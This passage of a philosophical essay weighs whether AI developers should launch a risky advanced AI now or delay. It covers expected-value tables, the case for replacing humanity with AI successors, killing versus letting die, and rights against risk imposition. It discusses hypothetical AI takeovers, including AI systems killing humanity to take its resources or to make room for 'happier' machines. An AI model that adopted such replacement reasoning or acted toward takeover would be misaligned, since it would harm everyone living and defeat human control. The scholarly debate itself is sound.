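Suppose, as before, that a surviving humanity would go on to include another 10²³ people. Let *v* be the value of the AI civilisation as a fraction of the value of that human future. If the AI civilisation is worthless, *v* is 0, and if it is exactly as good, *v* is 1. In the ten-year case, waiting lowers the chance of replacement by five percentage points. Measured in human lives, the expected gain to the future is:

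5 × 10²¹ × (1 − v)

Waiting also leads to 190 million extra deaths among living people. The gain to the future outweighs these deaths unless *v* is at least 1 or within about 4 parts in 10¹⁴ of it. If an AI civilisation were 99% as good as ours (*v* = 0.99), waiting would still gain the equivalent of 5 × 10¹⁹ lives, or over 260 billion for each extra death.

If *v* is above 1, the result is stronger than Barnett wants. With *v* at 1.01, launching now adds 5 × 10¹⁹ lives' worth of value to the future, because an early launch is more likely to kill everyone. Impersonal value would then favour the more dangerous launch even if AI cured no diseases. If the AI civilisation contained more suffering than happiness, *v* would be negative, and replacement by AI would be worse for the future than extinction by an asteroid.

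Barnett's argument is stronger if the future is smaller or matters less. The table shows how good the successors would have to be for launching now to be the better choice.

| How much the human future matters | Gain from waiting if successors are worthless | Launching now is better if *v* is above |
|---|---|---|
| As much as eight billion living people | 400 million | 52.5% |
| 40 billion future lives | 2 billion | 90.5% |
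| 10¹⁴ future lives | 5 trillion | 99.996% |
| 10²³ future lives | 5 × 10²¹ | 100%, less about 4 parts in 10¹⁴ |

Someone who places a modest upper limit on the value of the future could therefore find the prospect of fairly good successors decisive, but a longtermist who accepts the larger numbers could do so only if the two futures were almost exactly equal in expected value.

When critics challenged Barnett to show that an AI civilisation would be as valuable as a human one, he replied that it could turn out far better or far worse, and that people should suspend judgement. But not knowing *v* is different from knowing that it averages 1. If someone thinks 0 and 1.5 are equally likely, their expected value for *v* is 0.75; if they think 0 and 2.5 are equally likely, it is 1.25. Either way, the effect on the far future would far outweigh the 190 million deaths. Someone who cannot choose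 between these estimates does not know whether impersonal value favours waiting, but that is no reason to think it favours neither option.

Barnett's conclusion that only living people matter to the decision depends mainly on his doubt that anyone can predict the far future. Replacement alone would not justify setting the far future aside, but it supports his doubt by removing the clearest example of a predictable long-term loss, a universe with no one in it.

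Barnett also asks whether delay would change who ultimately controls the world, or only when control passes to AI. Suppose that AI systems would gradually replace humanity within 200 years even after a safe launch, and that the two futures would be alike from then on. If the population were ten billion and each person lived a century, about 20 billion people would live during those 200 years. The gain from waiting would then be 5% of 20 billion, or one billion lives, multiplied by (1 − *v*). Launching now would be better if *v* were above 81%. This is one of his best points, because the astronomical figures depend on a safe launch securing the future for humanity permanently.

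### Consciousness, values and inheritance

One reply is that AI successors might not be conscious. Bostrom has described a civilisation of this kind as "a Disneyland without children", full of marvels that nobody enjoys. Barnett thinks this worry is confused because it assumes that biological matter has some special quality that computers would lack. He also says that many effective altruists, whom he is mainly arguing against, are functionalists, who believe that consciousness depends on how a system processes information and not on what it is made of. He has found few articles in their literature that argue for delay on the grounds that AI will not be conscious.

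He expects economic pressure to make AI systems increasingly like persons, with complex preferences of their own. If they had no preferences, he argues, there would also be less reason to fear a takeover. His critic replied that it is an open question whether behaving like an agent involves preferences that matter morally. A system might pursue a goal very effectively and feel nothing. Such a system could be both dangerous and worthless as a successor. Someone who gives only a 20% chance that the successors would feel nothing, and otherwise expects them to do as well as humans, has an expected *v* of 0.8. That is high enough for an early launch only in the first row of the table.

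Other critics argued that AI systems would not care about the things humans care about, so a universe they controlled would be worse by our standards. Barnett asked whose standards these are. He said that his own values differ from those of most people, and that the values of people alive today differ from those of people who will live in 500 years. He suggested replacing "human values" with "North American values" in the argument to see how arbitrary it sounds. The critics answered that successive human generations share genes and culture, so they have much more in common with one another than with AI. Barnett replied that developers train AI on human writing and shape its behaviour, so it would not be an arbitrary alien mind.

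This is a reasonable point about AI systems in general, but replacement would leave the world to systems that had killed eight billion people who wanted to live. Such systems would probably care little about the welfare of others, so there would be less reason to expect them to create a civilisation full of happy beings. They could instead be devoted utilitarians who killed people to make way for something better, but nobody has given a reason to think this explanation is likelier.

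A further reply is that living people have no right to trade away their children's influence to AI. The critic who made it argued that each generation inherits obligations from the last and passes them on, much as people honour contracts and wills, but thought these obligations were much weaker towards the very distant future. Barnett answered that future AIs might be no worse than future humans from an impartial point of view. But the objection does not depend on that comparison, since a trustee who gives a child's inheritance to a stranger does wrong even if the stranger is equally deserving and would get more out of the money.

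### Is it speciesist to prefer human descendants?

Barnett suspects that the usual case for delay rests on *speciesism*, the practice of treating membership of a species as morally important in itself. He allows that a utilitarian could consistently support delay, for instance because AI might lack consciousness or cause immense suffering. But in his experience people seldom make that case carefully, and their aim seems to be for the human species to continue. He compares them to nationalists who care more about the survival of the nation than about the people in it.

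To weaken this preference, Barnett compares the replacement of humans by AIs with the ordinary turnover of generations. Even without AI, everyone now alive would eventually die, and people who do not yet exist would take over the world. In both cases, one group dies and another takes its place. Barnett regards the deaths as bad either way, but doubts that AI successors would be much worse than human ones.

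An AI takeover that killed people would be very different from children succeeding their parents. Most parents want their children to outlive them, and children do not normally kill their parents for their property. People now alive also have an average of 40 years left to live, so they would lose far more in a takeover than old people do when they die.

Barnett also offers a thought experiment. In one scenario, everyone now alive gets another 100 years in utopia and then dies painlessly, after which sentient aliens settle the Earth. In the other, everyone has two hellish years and a painful death, and new humans take over. He thinks most people would choose the first. They probably would, but that scenario gives them 98 more years of life and spares them misery. Their choice would show that they do not value the species above everything else. To find out whether they value it at all, one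 would have to ask whether they would give up a year or two of utopia to have humans come next.

The charge also fits some of its targets badly. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2025) collects prominent longtermists' definitions of humanity. Bostrom defines it as Earth-originating intelligent life. Greaves and MacAskill include any descendants with at least our moral status, even if they belong to another species or are not biological. Someone who defines humanity this way can welcome machine descendants and still dread a takeover. Torres notes that two people who agree that human extinction would be terrible may therefore have very different futures in mind, since one may want to preserve *Homo sapiens* and the other to improve on it.

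People can prefer human descendants for reasons other than biology. A farmer who leaves her land to an adopted son doesn't need her heirs to be biologically related to her, but she can still object to a stranger murdering her and taking the farm, even if he would run it very well.

### Replacement without killing

Some writers think humanity should make way for AI. The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that once people can design artificial creatures that would live much better lives than ours with fewer resources, they should engineer the extinction of the human race to make room for them. He calls this the *Artificial Replacement Thesis*. He assumes that such creatures could be conscious and that designers could leave out human failings such as cruelty, irrational desires and bodies that decay.

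Most people accept that it would be wrong to do great harm to future generations for a small benefit to ourselves, for example by continuing to warm the climate, even if the people who suffered would not otherwise have existed. Shiller thinks anyone who accepts this should also accept a duty to benefit future generations greatly when this requires only a small sacrifice from us. He argues that when every option leads to different people being born, there is no clear line between harming the future and failing to improve it. He does not offer a complete theory of why the future matters.

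Suppose the Earth could support either ten billion humans whose lives score 50 or twenty billion artificial people whose lives score 90. The artificial population is better on the total view, with 1.8 trillion points against 500 billion. It is also better on Thomas's wide and hard view, which gives no weight to the extra ten billion people but counts a gain of 40 points for each of the other ten billion. Anyone who adopted a wide view to avoid condemning the people of 2200 to miserable lives has to explain why the same reasoning does not support replacing humans.

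Shiller considers several objections:

- **Medicine could remove human failings instead.** He replies that it is probably easier to design a good mind from scratch than to repair ours, and that human bodies would still need a lot of food and land.
- **Hardship and imperfection give life depth.** Designers could include whatever amount is best, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans already had exactly the right amount.
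- **Humans add to the diversity of the world.** Artificial creatures could vary more than people do, and a few small human communities could remain.

He accepts that doubt about artificial consciousness is very reasonable, especially doubt that we could ever know whether a machine had it. Sceptics could also hold that humans have some irreplaceable value, or that we owe little to future people, but he finds neither view convincing.

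Shiller rules out forcing this change on living people and does not ask anyone to commit suicide. Humanity would die out because each generation had fewer children, or had artificial ones. He leaves open whether this would be a duty or merely a good thing to do, and says people may have a right to natural children if they want them. His argument therefore does not support launching an AI system with a 10% risk of killing everyone. It also depends on designers being able to choose the character of their successors, which developers who had lost control of an AI system would have failed to do.

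Even voluntary extinction might harm living people more than he supposes. Many would consider a life without children or grandchildren a very great loss, although he thinks artificial progeny would keep the last humans company. Danaher goes further in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, arguing that making such beings could give our own lives more meaning. One of his reasons concerns the *collective afterlife*, the human-like lives that continue after we die. This benefit seems to require successors who carry on something we care about, so a takeover by indifferent machines would not provide it.

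Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner known for his work on reinforcement learning, welcomes the arrival of designed minds as one of the great transitions in the history of the universe, comparable to the formation of stars and the beginning of life. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, he says people should be proud of bringing it about. He thinks they can choose whether to regard AI systems as their offspring or as something alien and horrifying. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports a speech in which he made a similar appeal to "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* says he had already argued in 2023 that it may be desirable, and even necessary, to grant advanced AI agents autonomy one day.

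Patel objected that kinship is not enough to make a successor acceptable. The Nazis were human, and nobody would happily hand power to a future generation of Nazis. Parents do not plan every detail of their children's lives, but they try to give them decent values, and he thought developers should do the same for AI. Sutton replied that humanity's record is poor and that people should not feel entitled to control the future just because they were here first. But he also thought it very important that change be voluntary. That condition excludes a violent takeover, and it would be hard to reconcile with launching an AI that risked one without people's agreement.

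### Going extinct and being extinct

Torres separates the process of *going extinct* from the state of *being extinct*. Almost everyone agrees that going extinct would be bad if it involved suffering or early deaths. People disagree about whether being extinct would also be bad.

On an *equivalence view*, a catastrophe that killed everyone would be bad only because of the harm to its victims, and it would be the worst possible catastrophe only because it had the most of them. *Further-loss views* also count the loss of whatever would be missing afterwards, such as future happiness. *Pro-extinctionist views* hold that the world would be better without humans, perhaps because human life contains so much suffering or does so much damage to other species. Most people who hold such views still condemn killing anyone to bring about extinction.

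These views give different verdicts on an extinction in which nobody dies early. Torres imagines a superintelligence that persuades everyone, with good arguments and no coercion, to stop having children. Humanity then dies out over 120 years. On an equivalence view, nothing bad has happened. On a further-loss view, the extinction may be an enormous tragedy, and the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". A pro-extinctionist would consider the outcome good.

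Torres, with some qualifications, holds an equivalence view, and so agrees with Barnett that a takeover is bad because of what happens to its victims. Barnett reaches this conclusion by supposing that AI would make up for the loss of humanity's future. On an equivalence view, humanity's absence is not itself a loss, so the conclusion does not depend on *v* and would be the same if an asteroid killed everyone. The equivalence view is therefore a much more secure basis for claiming that only living people matter to the decision, but anyone who holds it must also accept that nothing is lost if humanity peacefully dies out.

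Torres doubts that superintelligence is likely to kill everyone, but stresses how terrible that would be. People find it hard to feel the difference between one million deaths and eight billion. Dying with everyone else might also involve a kind of despair that other disasters do not, since victims could not take comfort in knowing that their families or their work would survive. In the ten-year case, this is a reason to count a death in a takeover as worse than a death from heart disease. If it were 1.5 times as bad, launching now would be equivalent to 1.2 billion ordinary deaths and waiting to about 1.17 billion, so waiting would be slightly better.

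Further-loss views support different answers about replacement, depending on which loss matters. The list of losses below comes from Torres.

| What would end with humanity | Could AI successors make up for it? |
|---|---|
| Future happiness | Yes, if they were conscious and lived well |
| Unfinished projects, such as a complete theory of the universe | Probably, if they took any interest in them |
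| The ability to act on moral reasons | Perhaps, though killing everyone would be evidence against it |
| The memory of people who have died | Only if they cared to preserve it |
| Friendship, family celebrations, singing and jokes | Not as human activities, though they might have their own |

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler, whom Torres quotes, argues that valuing something normally includes wanting it to last. Someone who loves a language or a musical tradition wants people to go on speaking or playing it. An equally good new tradition among machines would be welcome in its own right, but it would not continue the one that person loves. This objection to replacing humans with AI need not be speciesist, since machines that learned the old songs would preserve the tradition better than humans who had forgotten them.

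### Killing everyone to make room for happier beings

Barnett argues that a consistent utilitarian should mind replacement much less than many longtermists do. Knutsson uses a similar idea as an objection to utilitarianism in *The world destruction argument* (2019). He defends *negative utilitarianism*, which tells people only to minimise suffering. Philosophers often reject it because it implies that someone who could painlessly kill everyone should do so, since the dead do not suffer. Knutsson replies that traditional utilitarianism, which adds up happiness and subtracts suffering, has implications that are at least as bad.

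In Simon Knutsson's case *Suboptimal Earth*, someone can kill all humans, or all sentient beings on Earth, and replace them with new beings, such as sentient machines, whose future would contain more total well-being, perhaps only slightly more. Suppose humanity's future would contain 1,000 units of well-being and the machines' future 1,001, after counting the harm of the killing, so that *v* is just above 1. Traditional utilitarianism then implies that the killing is right. It implies the same in *Suboptimal Paradise*, where the people killed already live without any suffering.

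A utilitarian can accept the result and try to make it look less awful. Knutsson quotes Torbjörn Tännsjö, who imagines every star in the sky as home to blissful robots and thinks humans should make way for them. But as far as Knutsson knows, Tännsjö has never defended killing people to bring this about. Knutsson also argues that killing to prevent something terrible is easier to justify than killing to create extra happiness. A police officer may shoot someone who is about to murder others, but nobody may shoot a bystander to make room for a happier person. This contrast is a problem for traditional utilitarians, but it helps negative utilitarians less than he suggests, because the officer shoots an attacker, while most of the people a negative utilitarian would kill are threatening no one.

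Another reply is that killing everyone would never have the best results in practice. An AI system powerful enough to do it might fail to create the happy beings, or create suffering ones instead, so a careful and peaceful approach would probably be better. Knutsson accepts that this is plausible, but he thinks some future person might be confident enough in an AI system's values to calculate that killing everyone would have the best results. An AI system with utilitarian aims might also kill people because it needed their resources or expected them to interfere.

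Utilitarians can also say that people get better results by following ordinary moral rules than by calculating, and that a good person would therefore be unable to commit such a crime. Knutsson answers that this argument is about which habits people should have, and that the killing would still be the right act by the utilitarian standard, even if no decent person could carry it out. A choice that affects the whole future also seems the obvious occasion for utilitarians to calculate, if they ever should.

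In an online discussion of the paper, *How do most utilitarians feel about "replacement" thought experiments?* (2019), a commenter sympathetic to consequentialism added that utilitarians should want to commit in advance not to do such things, because they gain more from cooperating with other people than from fighting them. The commenter also cited Bostrom's view that a civilisation with billions of galaxies could easily leave one to the people who already exist. On the figures in *Astronomical Waste*, leaving them only the solar system would take one star in ten trillion.

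Only an extreme fanatic would begrudge people the star, but a traditional utilitarian still has to count leaving it to them as a loss if the machines could use it slightly better. Knutsson asked the commenter about a dictator who is too powerful to need anyone's cooperation, has made no promises, and is about to kill everyone. The commenter suggested that even this dictator might worry about living in a simulation, or about what similar rulers on other planets would do. Knutsson thought these considerations too speculative to rely on. The commenter, who did not identify as a utilitarian, accepted that one could describe a case in which a utilitarian dictator would commit atrocities, and took this as a reason to stop any such person from gaining power.

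Another participant changed the example so that nearly everyone had become a utilitarian and humanity chose to replace itself. Someone who replied found this much less repugnant, because people would be acting on their own beliefs and not necessarily harming anyone else. Traditional utilitarianism cannot explain the difference if total utility is the same in both versions. The people who die lose just as much in each, but in the first version someone takes it from them against their will.

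## Killing, letting die and the charge that delay kills

Barnett argues that slowing AI down kills people too, in reply to those who favor it, usually because they worry that a launch might kill everyone. He wrote that a ten-year pause that lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point would "kill" around 680 million people, assuming AI medicine could have saved them all. He noted that this is more than the combined death toll of both world wars, the Mongol conquests and three of the deadliest wars in Chinese history.

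Armies caused the deaths in those wars, directly or through famine and disease, whereas people who died during a pause would die of heart disease, cancer and old age. Barnett defends the comparison by arguing that if AI medicine would have greatly extended their lives, they would lose about as many years as people who die in wars. That may be true, but a similar loss of years doesn't show that anyone killed them.

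In a later exchange, a critic objected when Barnett said that a pause would cause grave harm to billions of people. The critic argued that a cancer patient can sue the factory whose pollution made her ill, but not the scientist who retired a year before finding a cure. Barnett answered that he would be just as dead either way, and that he cared about preventing the death, whether or not anyone could sue. The critic then accepted that dying harms the person who dies, but held that the disease is responsible, not whoever slowed the research. The word "harm" matters because people expect a stronger justification for a policy that harms someone than for one that fails to help. Legal liability is weak evidence about morality, but the critic is right that Barnett's wording makes a pause harder to defend before anyone has shown that it needs the stronger justification.

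### Doing, allowing and intending

In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) retell a case from the philosopher Philippa Foot. A driver is hurrying to the beach to save five people from the incoming tide. The only quick route is a narrow path, and a woman walking on it can't get out of the way in time. Most people think the driver must not run her over, even though the five will drown.

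The usual explanation is the *doctrine of doing and allowing*, which Warren Quinn named. It holds that reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing an equal harm. Shelly Kagan pointed out that this does not fully explain the case, because the driver would also be actively saving five people by driving on. The explanation therefore also needs the *harm-benefit asymmetry*, the principle that reasons against harming people are stronger than reasons to benefit others by the same amount.

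Fiona Woollard defends the doctrine by appealing to what it means for a body to belong to someone. As Unruh (2020) explains in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, Woollard thinks a woman's body would not really be hers if other people were free to damage it, or if she always had to use it to help others as much as she could. The same idea supports a strong ban on harming people and some freedom not to help them. On this view, a person in Nairobi has a claim against the developers of a fatal AI system that she does not have against a chemist who decides to become a teacher.

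The *doctrine of double effect* instead holds that harm is harder to justify when someone intends it, as a goal or as a means to one, than when they foresee it as a side effect. The standard example compares two bomber pilots. One kills civilians to terrify the enemy into surrendering, and the other destroys a weapons factory, knowing that the blast will kill as many civilians nearby. Only the first pilot intends the deaths, because his plan depends on them.

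The two doctrines can give different answers. Foot's driver does not intend to kill the woman, and he would be glad if she got out of the way, but most people still think he must not drive on. Foot made a similar point in her 1967 article on double effect. A hospital could save five patients by making a gas, but this would release lethal fumes into the room of another patient who can't be moved. The staff would not intend that patient's death, but it seems clear that they may not make the gas.

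### The laboratory that launches and the laboratory that waits

A laboratory that releases a fatal system is in much the same position as the hospital. Its staff want to cure people, and the deaths would defeat their purpose. No one could accuse them of intending to kill anyone, unless they launched to make room for happier machines, as in Knutsson's cases. But they would still have killed people. The main difference is that the fumes are certain to kill the patient, while the launch only might kill people. Whether a chance of killing is as objectionable as a certainty is a separate problem.

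A laboratory that waits allows people to die of diseases it did not cause. Barnett's critic argued that nobody has a right to the results of a scientist's work unless the public has already paid for it. This is plausible when the work has not yet been done, but much less so when a laboratory has a finished, safe cure and would lose nothing by handing it over. Letting someone die can be seriously wrong, and a decade's delay that let 620 million people die would need a very good reason even if it did not count as killing them.

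The critic also mentioned a surgeon who stops halfway through an operation and lets the patient die. The patient's family could sue, although the surgeon has only stopped helping. He has a special duty to continue because he accepted her as a patient and cut her open. A company that predicts AI will cure cancer has not taken on such a duty to anyone with cancer.

Some failures to act are harder to classify. Suppose a laboratory launches a system in March and learns in April that the system will kill everyone unless someone shuts it down. If the staff leave it running, they are failing to prevent deaths, but from a threat they created. Philosophers call this *letting oneself do harm*. Unruh argues in *Letting Climate Change* that climate change has a similar structure, so deontologists need an account of such cases if their theories are to offer guidance in the real world. It would be strange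 if the laboratory's duty in April were only as strong as a passer-by's, because its staff, unlike a passer-by, can still decide whether they end up having killed people.

### The government that forbids others to build

A government that bans advanced AI is harder to judge than a laboratory that waits, because the government stops others from helping. Barnett compares such a government to someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head to prevent an operation. He would say that person harms the patient, and the critic agreed.

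In a 1993 article on withdrawing aid, McMahan argues that whether removing protection counts as killing or letting die depends partly on who provided it. In one example, a boy stops a leak in a dyke with his finger, gets bored after many hours and goes home, and the flood kills the people in the town. He lets them die, because he has only stopped providing his own help. In another, a firefighter sets up a net under someone who has jumped from a burning building, and the jumper's enemy pulls it away. The enemy kills the jumper, although the fall was already under way. Removing protection that someone else provided can therefore be killing, even if the person who removes it had no part in causing the original danger.

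This seems to count against the government, which blocks a cure that the laboratory would have provided, although in McMahan's examples the protection already exists. On Woollard's account, ownership also matters, because removing a barrier to harm is more clearly a way of doing harm if the barrier belongs to the victim. Officials who confiscate a diabetic's insulin have killed her if she dies, but they take nothing of hers by refusing to license a laboratory that hopes to invent a better insulin. The man with the gun is an intermediate case, since the patient does not own the surgeon's skill but the surgeon was ready and willing to use it for her.

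The launch might also kill people who are not patients. Suppose a police officer stops Foot's driver before he reaches the woman on the path, and the five people on the beach drown. It would be absurd to say that the officer killed them. The five had a claim to help, but not to help that involved running someone over. If the driver had been about to take an empty road and the officer had stopped him out of spite, it would be fair to say that the officer killed them.

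Whether a ban kills people therefore depends partly on whether the developers had any right to launch. If it would be wrong to expose everyone to a 10% risk of death, the government is like the officer protecting the woman. If the launch would be permissible, perhaps because the risk is tiny or nearly everyone has agreed to it, the government is more like the man with the gun. Barnett accepts that his case for acceleration depends largely on the risk being low. He can't use the claim that delay kills to show that the risk is acceptable, because that claim is plausible only if the risk is already acceptable.

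The AI case is less simple than Foot's because everyone alive is both on the path, where the launch could kill them, and on the beach, where it could save them. A dying man might object that the ban denies him his only chance and that he would gladly take the 10% risk, but the launch would impose that risk on his neighbours too. Likewise, the officer would still stop the driver if one of the five were the woman's husband.

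The charge that delay kills is stronger against some bans than others. Software that designs antibiotics but could not take over anything endangers nobody, so a government that included it in a ban would be blocking a harmless rescue. A critic who debated Barnett on the 680 million figure expected that better policies could secure many of the benefits of a full pause while allowing much better medical research. Anyone who defends a ban by comparing the government to the police officer has good reason to prefer such policies.

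### Does the machine take the blame?

In an AI takeover, the system, not its developers, would kill people, perhaps by means the developers never imagined and against their instructions. Quinn suggested that the doctrine of doing and allowing should not cover harms that are remote from what we do and more directly the fault of someone else. If an AI system counts as someone else, the developers might claim that they only allowed the deaths.

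Foot wrote that having someone killed is not strictly killing him, but "seems just the same morally speaking". MacAskill and Mogensen agree. They imagine an arms trader who can sell weapons to a dictator. The trader knows that the dictator will use the weapons to murder civilians, and will buy from a competitor if the trader refuses. The trader should refuse, and MacAskill and Mogensen think the doctrine explains why, so it must cover harm that other people carry out.

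The trader knows what his customer will do, whereas AI developers hope that their system will behave well. A closer comparison might be a hospital that appoints a surgeon despite good evidence that he could be a murderer. If he kills his patients, both he and the hospital are guilty. Developers also have far more influence over their system's character than the hospital has over the surgeon's. If the system is not a responsible agent, it is a dangerous machine that the developers built and switched on, and they have nobody to share the blame with.

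MacAskill and Mogensen also discuss Frances Kamm's example of such a machine. A town considers buying an AI-controlled ambulance. Whenever the ambulance is carrying several patients who will die unless they reach hospital quickly, the AI disables the brakes and runs over anyone in the way. Everyone in the town is equally likely to need the ambulance or to be in its path, so buying it improves each person's chance of survival. MacAskill and Mogensen think it would still be wrong for the town to buy it, even though no human driver would decide to run anyone over.

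Perhaps buying the ambulance seems wrong because the AI takes the place of a human driver and so must obey the same rules. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that it would seem just as wrong if the law required every vehicle to drive itself and nobody thought of the AI as replacing a person. They offer no evidence of how many people share this reaction, and some would probably accept the ambulance if it saved thousands of lives for each person it ran over. But the example shows that having a machine do the killing does not obviously turn it into something the owners merely allow. It also casts doubt on the idea that a launch must be permissible if it improves everyone's prospects.

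### Killings and failures to save in the ten-year case

In the ten-year case, launching now leads to 800 million expected deaths, and waiting leads to 990 million. The table separates the deaths that developers would cause from those they would fail to prevent, and adds the option of never launching.

| | Launch now | Wait ten years, then launch | Never launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected killings | 800 million | 370 million | none |
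| Failures to save | none | 620 million | 8 billion, over the rest of their lives |

Developers who wait still risk killing people, because the system they eventually launch has a 5% chance of killing everyone. Compared with launching now, waiting means they fail to save 620 million more people but kill about 430 million fewer in expectation. Waiting is better than launching now if a killing is more than about 1.44 times as bad as a failure to save. If it is more than about 20 times as bad, never launching is better still.

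Most people think that Foot's driver may not kill one person to save five. If that is because killing is worse than letting die by some fixed multiple, the multiple must be more than five, which is well within the range where waiting is best. This calculation assumes that a 10% chance of killing someone counts for a tenth as much as killing them. It also assumes that the ban on killing can be weighed against ordinary benefits. For someone who thinks that such benefits cannot justify a killing, the calculation applies only once the stakes are high enough to override the ban.

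The same method gives Barnett a stronger case when applied to his own figures. The pause he considers would lower the risk from 2% to 1%, preventing about 87 million expected killings, but it would also lead to 680 million failures to save. A killing would have to be about eight times as bad as a failure to save for the pause to be worthwhile. Many people would accept a multiple that high, but someone could reasonably reject it and still favour waiting in the ten-year case.

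The calculation so far applies to developers who decide for themselves when to launch. For a government, the result depends on whether a ban counts as killing. If the government is like the man with the gun, a ten-year ban kills the people who die in the meantime. The government would then be killing 620 million people to stop others from killing about 430 million in expectation, which a constraint against killing would normally rule out. If the government is more like the police officer, it is only preventing a rescue that the developers had no right to attempt, so it kills nobody and protects people from being killed.

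### The paralysis argument

All of this assumes that a ban on doing harm makes sense. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that such a ban has absurd results once people consider the long-term effects of their actions.

They start from the fact that small delays change which children people conceive. They estimate that someone who slightly alters the timing of 700,000 person-days has probably changed one conception. A single drive to the supermarket may not do that, but it significantly risks it, and the effects multiply as the new person goes through life. An average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and three in every thousand accidents are fatal, so about one in a hundred new drivers will be involved in a fatal accident. Over the centuries, a trip to buy milk could lead to hundreds or thousands of deaths that would not otherwise have happened, and could prevent about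 as many.

Consequentialists can let the deaths and the rescues cancel out, but people who accept the harm-benefit asymmetry can't. MacAskill and Mogensen illustrate this with enchanted dice. Rolling them earns you a dollar and also either saves a life or kills someone, with roughly even chances. Most deontologists would say you must not roll. But driving to the supermarket seems to be a similar gamble, in which you gain groceries instead of a dollar.

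Suppose the trip causes 1,000 distant deaths and prevents 1,000 others, and that causing a death counts five times as much as preventing one. The trip then scores 1,000 minus 5,000, or −4,000. If you stay at home, a similar number of people will die or survive as a result, but you only allow these outcomes. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that allowing a benefit counts for as much as providing one, so the deaths and rescues you allow cancel out and staying at home scores zero. The same reasoning applies to almost everything else people do, which implies that they should do as little as possible.

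MacAskill and Mogensen present this conclusion as a reason to doubt the usual principles about harm, and they consider several ways to avoid it. One is to ignore effects that nobody could foresee. They reply that if this means ignoring any outcome below a certain probability, it would allow someone to press a button whose chance of killing a million people was just under that threshold. Another is to say that the chain of causes is too long and complicated for the driver to count as doing harm. But if a magician invites you to press a button on a box full of unknown machinery, and you know that a man in the front row will die as a result, you kill him by pressing it, however complicated the machinery is.

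MacAskill and Mogensen's preferred solution is to try to improve the distant future. If a woman's work makes human extinction less likely, its expected benefits are also long-term and may be large enough to justify the harm she does in the process. But this justifies only the work, so she would have to devote practically her whole life to it. They accept that this is extremely demanding, and suggest that consequentialists and deontologists might live in much the same way.

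*Deontology the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that even this would not work, because anything that makes a long human future more likely also makes a future full of terrible suffering more likely. If harms count for so much more than benefits, working to prevent extinction would be forbidden too. This objection is serious, and it gives deontologists even more reason to look for a mistake in the original argument.

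### What the replies mean for AI developers

The same essay points out that having a child also changes who will exist for centuries. Few deontologists think having children is wrong, so either the asymmetry is weaker than the paralysis argument needs or something else has gone wrong. In another of the essay's examples, a driver unknowingly cuts off a bank robber in traffic. The robbery happens a few minutes later and goes a little differently, but the driver has not harmed the people in the bank. Perhaps shoppers who change which people cause accidents in the year 2300 have not harmed the victims either.

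Unruh's answer is more precise. She first considers limiting the ban to harms that are foreseeable or fairly direct. This would explain why a murderer's grandparents have not killed anyone. But she thinks it does not solve the problem, because people can foresee that their actions will lead to some deaths even if they have no idea whose. Nobody should tip an unknown chemical into a well knowing only that it will eventually turn poisonous. She also argues that people must be free to take small risks with others, for example by cooking with gas, or they would have little control over their own lives. But this freedom does not cover the long-term deaths, because they are almost certain.

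Her solution is to ask whether an action increases anyone's risk at the time of acting. Suppose Ann puts a rock on the rail of a motorway bridge, where it will probably fall on a car. Ann has put drivers in danger, and the ban on doing harm applies. Now suppose a rock is already on the rail and Ann swaps it for an identical one. The new rock will probably fall at a different moment and hit a different car, but no driver was safer before the swap. Driving to the supermarket is like swapping the rocks, because for any particular person in the distant future, the drive is as likely to prevent their early death as to cause it.

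In *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, Unruh (2023) argues that when an action increases nobody's risk of harm, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. This seems to me the best of the replies, because it explains what is wrong with endangering people without forbidding ordinary life.

It also leaves the ban in place for AI developers. A driver has no reason to think that a trip to the shops endangers any particular person, but developers who put the risk of extinction at 10% know exactly whom they are endangering. In the ten-year case, a healthy 20-year-old woman in a rich country has about a 5.7% chance of dying if developers wait, either from ordinary causes during the decade or from the later launch. An immediate launch raises her risk to 10%. It lowers an 80-year-old man's risk from roughly two-thirds to 10%, but on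 Unruh's view the ban applies as long as the launch increases someone's risk.

Her view is less helpful when several companies are racing. Suppose a laboratory is sure that a rival will launch an equally dangerous system next month. On her view, launching first seems only to replace one threat with another, so it would be no worse than letting the rival go ahead. The arms trader could make the same argument about his competitor, but most people think he should still refuse to sell.

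In practice, a laboratory can rarely be so sure that its rival would launch. If there is even a 20% chance that the rival would hold back, launching first raises everyone's risk of death from 8% to 10%, or 160 million additional expected deaths, and the excuse no longer works. Two laboratories might each claim that their own launch makes no difference because the other would launch anyway, although nobody would be in danger if both stopped.

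## Imposing risk and lesser harms without consent

No AI developer plans to kill anyone, and a laboratory that launches a system with a 10% risk of killing everyone will probably kill nobody. Even if nobody dies, the laboratory will have exposed eight billion people to a danger that most of them never accepted. Anyone who thinks this wrongs them even if they survive must believe that people have a right not to be put at risk as well as a right not to be killed.

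### Russian roulette and toast

A man points a six-chamber revolver loaded with one bullet at a sleeping woman and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, and she never finds out. In *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, Smith (2024) points to several signs that the man has infringed her rights: his enjoyment could never justify the act, a bystander could have used force to stop him, and a court could punish him severely.

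The obvious explanation, that she has a right not to be put at risk, faces a problem because nearly everything people do puts others at some risk. Someone driving to work might run over a pedestrian, and someone making toast might start a fire that kills the neighbours. If any chance of harm were enough to violate the right, nobody would be permitted to do either. Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of violating someone's rights can be and still violate them, and Judith Jarvis Thomson took up the same puzzle.

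One possible solution, which Thomson discussed, is to limit the right to risks above some threshold. Nozick objected that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. A theory that sets no minimum for harms has no principled basis for setting one for probabilities. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, agrees that any such limit would have to come from outside the theory of rights.

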